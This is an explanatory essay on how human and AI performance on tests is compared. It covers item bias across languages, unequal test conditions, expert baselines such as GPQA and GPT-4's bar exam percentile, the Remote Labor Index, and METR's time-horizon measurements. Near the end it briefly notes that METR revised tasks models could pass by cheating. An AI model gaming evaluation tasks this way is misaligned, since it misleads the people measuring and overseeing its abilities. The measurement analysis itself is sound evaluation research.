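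On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF. These percentages exclude the anchors, which were the most stable items. If no anchors had DIF, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. Dhar and colleagues set no minimum effect size, but the shifts averaged 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, well above the ETS limit of 0.41 for negligible DIF. Estimation error accounts for some of the size of these shifts. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%).

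The same models answered in every language, so these results show that an item's difficulty for a given set of AI systems can vary with its language. An item that favours students over chatbots in English may not do so in Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to language.

Paquin and Jain compared different families of models. With Meta's Llama family as the reference group, they found at least moderate DIF on 30% of MMLU items for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Many of the 1,000 models were modified copies of one another, and together they covered only 50 combinations of family and size, so a family's result may largely describe one or two original models. Still, models that differ this much can't represent AI systems in general. The same type of statistical test flagged 77% of the chemistry items and 73% of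 the entrance exam items when comparing people with chatbots. The tests and samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap between people and chatbots looks larger than the gap between families of models.

Averaging the scores of several models can hide differences between them. On item 4 of the physics test, about 84% of students answered correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Flash, 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and zero for GPT-5.2. The models' average of 44% makes the item look hard for AI, even though Gemini 3 Flash did better than the students. A claim that an item is easier for people or for AI should therefore name the models.

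### Unequal test conditions

Even with identical items, people and models may not get the same chance to show what they can do. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from psychology to this problem. *Competence* is the knowledge or capacity a system has, and *performance* is what it does in a particular situation. A system that fails an item may lack the competence, or it may have the competence but be unable to show it in that situation.

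Firestone gives the example of images that look like static to people but that an image classifier labels as, say, an armadillo. This is weaker evidence than it seems that machines see very differently from us, because the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say that they see nothing. In experiments where people also had to choose between labels, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Firestone recommends putting similar limits on people and machines, or adapting the task to each where identical conditions would be unfair.

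In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Lampinen described a comparison in which people had been better prepared than models. Earlier research had concluded that people handle sentences with clauses nested inside one another more reliably than language models do, but the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt containing much less material than the human training, they did better than the people had. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people might have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

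Instructions can greatly change how well a model does on an item. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six conditions, 20 times each. The model never answered correctly without extra instructions. Facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised its success rate to 30%, and a prompt that made the model state the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. The model evidently had the knowledge, but the prompt arguably supplied part of the skill, since most of the difficulty is in working out what the task requires. A user who doesn't know to add such a prompt will still get the wrong answer.

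Thinking time also matters. GPT-5.2's average on the physics test rose from 73% to about 85% with its reasoning mode on. In Wunderlich's survey, people only had to press one of two buttons, while models had to give a reason with their answer. If people had also had to write a reason, more of them might have noticed that the car has to be there. Equal time limits wouldn't make the comparison fair, because ten minutes can be far too short for a person and more than enough for a model.

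The number of attempts is easier to adjust for. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Comparing that figure with people's results from one attempt would make the model look much better than a person who succeeds 50% of the time. The comparison is reasonable only if people also get five attempts and someone can recognise the successful attempt, for example by running a program's tests.

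Tools change what an item measures. A question about a rare disease no longer depends much on memory if test takers can use a search engine, and a physics problem depends less on arithmetic if they have a calculator. The choice of tools and other test conditions depends on the claim the scores are meant to support. To compare what people and models can do at their best, testers should give both enough practice, time and help with the format. To predict performance at work, they should use the conditions of the job, even if those suit one side better.

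### A biased item or a second ability

Some of these causes are unrelated to the construct. Hardly anyone would count having seen the answers, or guessing the meaning of a mistranslated word, as part of knowing physics. Such causes bias the comparison, and the remedy is to fix or drop the item. Other causes are real differences in a skill that the test requires. Remembering rare facts is part of medicine, and noticing an impossible premise is arguably part of good reasoning. In these cases, the test measures several abilities, which people and models have in different proportions.

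Item 4 of the physics test shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of cause explains a result. Alice passes under a bridge in a boat while a drone flies from one bank of the river to the other, and Roberto watches from the bridge. Test-takers have to say whether the drone moves faster relative to Alice than relative to Roberto. The correct answer is yes, because the drone flies at right angles to the boat's course, but only the drawing shows the right angle. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that one can't tell without knowing the speeds. That answer could well be correct if the drone were flying diagonally.

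Suppose that success depends on two skills and on any flaw in the drawing that misleads models but not people:

log-odds of success = physics ability + skill with drawings − difficulty − effect of the flaw

Log-odds of −4 mean a success rate of about 2%, which is consistent with no successes in 30 runs. Three explanations, with invented numbers, all lead to that value:

| Explanation | Physics ability | Skill with drawings | Difficulty | Effect of the flaw | Log-odds |
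|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand relative motion | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| The model reads drawings poorly | 3 | −6 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| This drawing misleads the model | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −4 |

More runs on this item could not distinguish the explanations. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 misdescribed the drone's path in all 30 runs and then applied the right physics to that path, which counts against the first explanation. Adding a sentence to the item saying that the drone flies straight across would test this directly. If accuracy then rose, the drawing was the obstacle.

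A tester could choose between the other two explanations by redrawing the scene or looking at other items with drawings. Most of GPT-5.2's errors on four other items also came from misreading pictures, which suggests a general weakness with drawings rather than a flaw in this drawing.

Even a firm answer would not settle whether the item is biased. As with the diagrams on the chemistry test, that depends on whether the people using the test count reading drawings as part of the construct. If both skills matter to them, they would learn more from separate scores for written and drawn items than from a total.

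## What a claim to exceed expert performance rests on

A claim that a model exceeds expert performance requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items as the model. Even when the items are sound, the result can depend on who those people were, how hard they tried and how the tester combined their answers.

### The experts behind GPQA

In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. People who had or were working towards a PhD in a question's field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The best GPT-4 setup scored 39%.

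Besides the 65% expert baseline, Rein and colleagues gave a figure of 74%, which excludes clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. A model that scored 70% would exceed the experts' actual score but fall short of what they might have scored with a second look.

Neither number is a single expert's score, because biologists answered the biology questions and physicists the physics questions. Someone who got 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two would average about 44% on a test split equally among the three. A model that scored 60% in every field would be well ahead of that person on the whole test but behind the experts as a group. The comparison with one person suits someone who can hire only one expert, and the comparison with the group suits someone who can send each question to the right specialist.

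Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose these questions mainly because experts had agreed on the answer and most non-experts had got it wrong. This selection inflates the scores of the experts whose answers determined it. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, and a tester kept only the questions that two experts had both answered correctly, those two would score 100% on the subset, but new experts would still average 65%.

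Recruiting new people avoids the problem, and OpenAI did so in 2024 to compare them with its model o1. The new experts, all with PhDs, averaged about 70% on the Diamond questions, and o1 scored about 77%. OpenAI said this meant that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 92%, which leaves little doubt about the item claim but also means that later models can't improve much on this score.

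### Averages, votes and effort

Suppose that three experts each have a 65% chance on every question and that their mistakes are independent. The tester can then report at least three baselines:

| Statistic | Experts' score |
|---|---|
| Average of the three | 65% |
| Majority vote, counting questions that at least two got right | 72% |
| Questions that at least one got right | 96% |

A model that scores 70% does better than the average expert but worse than the experts' vote. Developers sometimes take a vote over many runs of a model, and the natural human counterpart is a panel, not an average person. The 96% figure, which counts a question as correct if any of the three experts gets it right, is relevant only if somebody can tell which answer is right.

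The score an AI system needs to beat the best human tested depends on how many people were tested. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 12 will score about 76% on average and the best of 100 about 85%.

Small groups also give imprecise averages. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on an average of 12 people is about 13 points. With three people it is about 50 points, which makes the baseline almost useless. Twelve accountants were probably enough for Mercor's gap between 37% and 100%, but they wouldn't be enough to establish a lead of five points.

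Testers use few people because skilled time is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* mentions that GPQA cost about a hundred thousand dollars, which many academics found shocking. It estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

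Pay also affects how hard people try. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has generally played down its data on how often people succeed at its tasks, because the participants had too little incentive to finish the long ones. A low human success rate on a 20-hour task may mostly reflect people giving up. However, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that taking human failures into account, rather than leaving them out, would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

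In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies with human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of "super-human" performance. Their recommendations cover every stage of the process and include defining the population of interest, recruiting enough people from it, giving people and models comparable conditions, and reporting uncertainty. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and used it to review the 115 studies.

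*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for much the same facts. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualified them, how the developer recruited them, how much time they had and what resources they could use. If the report calls them experts, it should name their fields. It should briefly justify summarising the human results with any statistic other than the mean or the one used for the model. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible.

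A checklist lets readers see that "expert" meant, say, five graduate students with an hour each. That is often enough for them to decide how much to trust the claim, although a checklist can't make a weak baseline strong.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael James Bommarito and their co-authors ran the simulation. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported their result as a combined score of 297, while OpenAI reported 298.

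OpenAI's technical report cited no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, identified its likely origin as a footnote in a draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The charts people find online come from Illinois, which used a similar exam until 2019. The February chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

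Most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test-takers were repeating it. The middle score on the Illinois February chart is about 264, against 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
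| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates from a model. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution, took its average from official data and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. (For those who passed, the abstract gives 48th, the paper's figure for a score of 300, instead of 45th.) VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected the lower percentile. But the objection to the February chart doesn't depend on the model, since using the July chart alone lowers the percentile by more than 20 places.

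The right row depends on the claim. In remarks quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez favoured first-time test-takers as the general comparison, and people who passed if the percentile is meant to reflect performance against actual lawyers. Even the second comparison uses only people's scores from when they took the exam, and someone who passed ten years ago might well do worse today.

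Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions and got 75.6% accuracy, close to the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues got. But the essay score is less reliable than the percentile table suggests. Official graders mark essays with a detailed guide, after training and calibrating their marks on 30 sample essays. Katz and colleagues, who were lawyers but reported no training in bar exam grading, compared GPT-4's essays with published "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose own scores are unknown. They also did not grade blind at first.

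The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is much better supported than the claim that it scored in the top 10%. A pass mark is a fixed score, so it doesn't depend on who else sat the exam. GPT-4 got 158 of 200 on the multiple-choice half. To reach Arizona's pass mark of 273, which ABA Journal described as high, it needed 115 on the essays, and Katz and colleagues gave it 140. It would have failed only if they had overscored the essays by more than 25 points.

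### Why percentiles move so easily

If scores follow a normal distribution, the percentile depends on the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

percentile = 100 × Φ((score − group average) / group standard deviation)

First-time test-takers average 287.6, and Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above their average, or at about the 62nd percentile if scores are normally distributed. The same answers would put GPT-4 at the 72nd percentile if the standard deviation were half as large, and at the 56th if it were twice as large.

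Where many people have similar scores, a small difference in score makes a large difference in rank. Going from 290 to 300 moves a test-taker from the 53rd to the 64th percentile of first-timers, while going from 350 to 360 adds only two percentile points. A model near the middle can therefore rise many percentiles between versions after a small gain in score, while a model near the top can improve a lot with little change in its percentile.

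In Martínez's tests, changing only the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among first-time test-takers who passed. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples.

The result depends on the mix of items, as it did in the invented test with eight items of one type and two of the other. GPT-4 scored 14.2 points above the average first-time test-taker on multiple choice and 3.8 points below on essays. GPT-4 comes out ahead because the exam weights the two halves equally, a choice made without language models in mind. If multiple choice counted for less than about 21% of the total, GPT-4 would be below average.

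In April 2025, Fauss wrote that a language model passes the bar exam "with flying colors". Martínez doubts that the exam is a good measure of competence as a lawyer, even for people. A better comparison group would not fix this problem, because the exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions.

### When the tasks are the work

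A client who needs a logo can compare a model's logo with a freelancer's and choose one. The client doesn't have to assume that the two share an ability called design, or that the project is equally hard for both. If the model's file won't open, the client rejects it, even if the model has good taste. So when the tasks are themselves the work of interest, comparing results can support a claim about that work without measurement invariance. This is the best defence of head-to-head comparisons between people and AI systems, and it succeeds for claims limited to that work.

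The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this ideal. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers their past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects had taken people a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and had cost a mean of $633 (median $200).

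An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators compare the two products and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. Over a third of the products from the agents tested were incomplete, and nearly a fifth included corrupted files. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a rate of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way from the choice of projects, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

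People score 100% on the index by construction, because each project has one human product, which Mazeika and colleagues selected as a successful one. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean less than half of human performance. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes produce worse work than the first. If the two were equally skilled and one product always came out better, the second freelancer would pass half the time. Ties count as passes, which would raise that figure, but freelancers probably sold some of their better work, which would lower it. To find the human success rate, somebody would have to pay new freelancers to redo the projects.

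The evaluators' judgments matter more now than they did in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but that was when nearly every product was a clear failure. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. If each passed a random 41%, they would agree about 52% of the time, so high agreement at that pass rate would be evidence of reliability. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the products became more complex. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, which is enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client wanted, but may not be enough to find a subtle error in a set of architectural plans.

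Mazeika and colleagues also argue more broadly that an AI system that could do all current remote work, without having been fitted to those particular tasks, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills and could therefore take over new jobs as they arise. That may be true, but it is an ability claim, because it relies on success on one set of tasks to predict success on others. Evidence that people with certain skills can retrain for new jobs doesn't necessarily apply to models.

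### METR's comparisons with skilled people

METR's November 2026 results show how much a comparison between models and experts depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, described models as weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Software can check or score the results of most coding tasks, so researchers can compare a model's results with a person's without a theory of programming ability. If two programs give the same output, the faster one is better for producing it.

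Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff still considered none of the designs useful, so a design presumably didn't have to be useful to meet the bar.

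The results support separate claims about coding and judgment, but they don't establish that models have more ability in one than the other. An average over all of METR's tasks would mostly reflect how many of each kind METR had included. Accepting the judgment results also requires more trust in the graders, because a score for a philosophical argument has to be compared with somebody's opinion, while a program's speed is the same whoever measures it. If that opinion is a human consensus, people may have an advantage both because they judge better and because they share the graders' habits of thought.

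### The population the tasks come from

Comparing finished work avoids the need for a common ability scale, but generalising beyond the tested tasks still requires a representative sample. If a model completed 41% of 240 projects, the claim that it can do 41% of remote freelance work is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how well those projects represent such work as a whole.

Mazeika and colleagues chose projects for the Remote Labor Index by starting with Upwork's 64 categories of work. They dropped categories that need physical labour, those whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking, and those that their evaluation platform couldn't display, such as back-end programming. That left 43 eligible categories, and the final projects cover 23. They also excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. They collected 550 projects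 and kept fewer than half. The average completion time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs, which suggests that the projects are typical in length but doesn't show that their content is typical.

If the tested kinds of work make up a share s of the whole, then

overall rate = s × rate on tested kinds + (1 − s) × rate on untested kinds

Suppose the tested kinds make up 60% of the work (s = 60%, a made-up figure). With a rate of 41.3% on those kinds and no information about the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 25% to 65%. It is also unclear whether the exclusions raise or lower the models' overall score, since leaving out client contact probably helps them and leaving out back-end programming probably hurts them.

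The ranking of models can also depend on how projects within the sample are weighted. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more ($1,180 against $858). Both models completed so few that the difference could easily be luck, but the same reversal could happen with larger numbers. A business that pays for projects by value would need different weights from a policymaker who wants to know how many jobs are affected.

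Benchmarks generally favour tasks that a program can grade, and real work differs from these tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), compares extrapolations from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. The extrapolated length of task that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare different kinds of measurement, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are less difficult and easier to check.

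A random sample of people's actual work would support such claims better than a collection of easily graded tasks. An employer could list a month's tasks, draw some at random, have both an employee and a model do each one, and ask graders to judge the results without knowing which came from the model. The employer would have to keep the tasks that are awkward to grade, because METR's evidence suggests that models are most likely to trail people on those.

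## How time horizons are measured from human working time

METR's time horizons depend on how long people took to complete its tasks, not on how well they scored, so any error in the human times carries over into the horizon.

### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems. The third collection supplied 66 tasks that take people seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A task of about an hour might be writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task might be making a program that simulates trading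 run 30 times faster.

The measurement has five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them.
2. METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's human time.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times (eight in the original paper, six more recently), and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to human time.
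5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The average in step 2 is a *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary mean is 5. Kwa and colleagues chose it because people's times are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts models' success better. METR estimates that using the ordinary mean would make the averages about 25% longer.

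The curve in step 4 is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and log is the natural logarithm. If human time is in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR estimates a and b for each model separately.

Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6:

| Human time | log₂(minutes) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
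|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 10 | −1.8 | 14% |

At 50% success, the log-odds are zero and log₂(human time) equals a / b, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) = 2^7 = 128 minutes. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.386) / 0.6), or about 26 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical of the models in the original paper.

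The time horizon method uses an item response model with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty, so it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is false for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

Each AI model also has its own slope b, whereas in the usual two-parameter item response model each item has its own discrimination. As a result, which of two AI models has the longer horizon can depend on the success rate. A second model with a = 5 and b = 0.75 has a shorter 50% horizon than the first (102 minutes against 128) but a longer 80% horizon (28 minutes against 26).

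A model's 50% horizon can fall when the model does better on short tasks. METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

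### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. A model with this horizon still fails many one-hour tasks (about a third in the invented example), so someone can't hand over every task shorter than two hours. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if at least 98% of attempts succeed.

METR doesn't report horizons at success rates as high as 99%. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. A higher share of faulty tasks could keep every model's success rate below 99% and make all their horizons zero.

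The length of a task is also different from the total amount of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could each take one. When METR refers to long tasks, it means ones that are hard to split up this way, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

The two hours also refer to the working time of skilled people who come to each task as outsiders. METR's participants have about five years' experience on average, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer.

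Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a few real problems in METR's own code. The code's maintainers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors did. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On work like this, a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The range is rough because it comes from only four problems, and on one of them the contractor's solution still needed changes. METR designs the tasks in its main suite to need little background knowledge, so an insider's advantage should be smaller there.

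### How well METR knows the human times

Time horizons are based on few human attempts, though many people quote them to the nearest hour. Kwa and colleagues give several counts of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, from 454 to 558, or about four to five per task. Only 286 attempts succeeded. METR had no usable successful attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the time, for example from similar tasks or trial runs.

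METR (2026) measured the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the noise: by METR's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

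Random errors in task times tend to inflate the time horizons of models that complete the longest tasks, because the tasks METR lists as longest will include many whose length it has overestimated. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for noise would lower the 50% horizons of the leading models in March 2026 by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

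The long tasks have the weakest data. In the suite that METR adopted in January 2026, 31 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Those five are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the suite contains five of these, and both counts were six in the original suite.

If so, even the five times are not ordinary measurements. RE-Bench participants were told to get the best score they could within 8 hours. METR set the length of every RE-Bench task at 8 hours, and counts a model as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. So 8 hours is a reasonable label, but nobody timed how long people needed to reach a score chosen beforehand.

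On very short tasks, part of the measured time has little to do with how hard the work is. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Leaving out the failed attempts

METR calculates human times only from successful attempts. Suppose three people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 8 hours, and the third gives up after 6. METR would record 4 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 8. If the third person had kept going and finished in 16 hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be about 6.3 hours. Leaving out the failed attempt therefore makes the task look shorter than it is, and models that complete it get too little credit.

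Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, measuring how people's chance of success rises with time on every task would take far more attempts than METR could afford. Second, people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in that particular task. If the third person had quit after 20 minutes to do something else, the failure would be almost no evidence of the task's length.

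The payment scheme made such failures more likely. Participants earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, so they could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up early and moving on to a more promising task. Still, Kwa and colleagues accept that some failures reflect real difficulty. They expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

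This bias works in the opposite direction to the one from noise. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler suggests that counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If that range and METR's central estimate of a 30% reduction for noise are both right, the two corrections together would change the leading models' horizons by between −10% and +3%. It is reassuring that the corrections nearly cancel, but each is uncertain, and they may not be independent.

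### The horizon of METR's own participants

METR can also score its human participants as if they were a model, by counting their failures and fitting the same curve. Kwa and colleagues got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours this way, compared with the 8 hours or so one might expect given that METR paid participants for up to 8 hours per task.

Taken literally, the human figure would mean that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements, had overtaken skilled professionals by August 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, mainly because of the payment scheme. They seem right that the participants could have achieved more with better incentives, but nobody knows how much longer their horizon would have been. To find out, METR would have to pay people to persist on long tasks.

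METR's participants succeeded on about 28% of eight-hour tasks, according to the fitted curve. A model with an eight-hour horizon, which means a 50% success rate on such tasks, would have done much better than these people on the longer tasks, at least under the conditions METR gave them. An eight-hour horizon is therefore not equivalent to the performance of a person with eight hours to spend.

One proposal is to mark human level at the point where a model's success curve crosses the curve for people, instead of at a fixed success rate. Setting the two formulas equal gives

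log₂(crossing time) = (a_model − a_people) / (b_model − b_people)

METR's fitted values are about 2.55 and 0.39 for its participants and 4.1 and 0.58 for GPT-5. With unrounded values, the curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where GPT-5 and the participants both succeeded only about 35% of the time. GPT-5 was more likely than the participants to succeed on shorter tasks and less likely on longer ones.

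In one respect, this comparison needs weaker assumptions than the time horizon. It shows whether people or models succeeded more often on tasks of a given length, which is a claim about those tasks. Human time is used only to group the tasks by length, so it doesn't have to measure how difficult they are for a model.

The task length at which the human and model success curves cross is a poor number to report because it becomes extremely unstable when the slopes are similar. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.40, against 0.38 for people in the same calculation, and the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-paid people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% given by the curve, the crossing time would have been 36 minutes. Showing the two success rates side by side at task lengths that both people and models attempted would be more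 informative. In METR's data, Opus 4.5 was ahead at nearly all of these lengths, but the 36-minute figure shows how much this depended on the participants' motivation.

### Why the trend is more robust than the horizons

In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler examined how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. METR's standard calculation treats each time as exact, whether it comes from several people, one person or a researcher's estimate. Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

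A systematic error would matter more. If METR's participants were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people usually differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28 hours. But the *doubling time*, the time it takes for the horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Under the formula, if every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon is too short by the same factor. Correcting this changes a rise from 1 hour to 4 hours into a rise from 2.3 hours to 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings over the same period. The choice between freelancers and experienced employees would not affect the doubling time either, as long as one group were faster by the same factor on every task.

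An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which can't be tested with the published data. Suppose the people on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on one-minute tasks, with the difference growing steadily in between. The measured range from 1 minute to 16 hours covers 9.9 doublings, and the corrected range would cover 10.9, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter.

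The same error has a larger effect on estimates of recent progress, which cover a smaller range of task lengths. If the whole twofold difference arose between 1 hour and 16 hours, four measured doublings would really be five, and the true doubling time would be 20% shorter. If METR's researchers had instead overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, four doublings would really be three, and the doubling time would be a third longer. One of the original METR paper's main authors similarly considers the long-run trend safe because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, but he cites a colleague's warning that errors in the long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

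### New tasks and the 27-hour horizon

The choice of tasks has changed the doubling time more than ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times did. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

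| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

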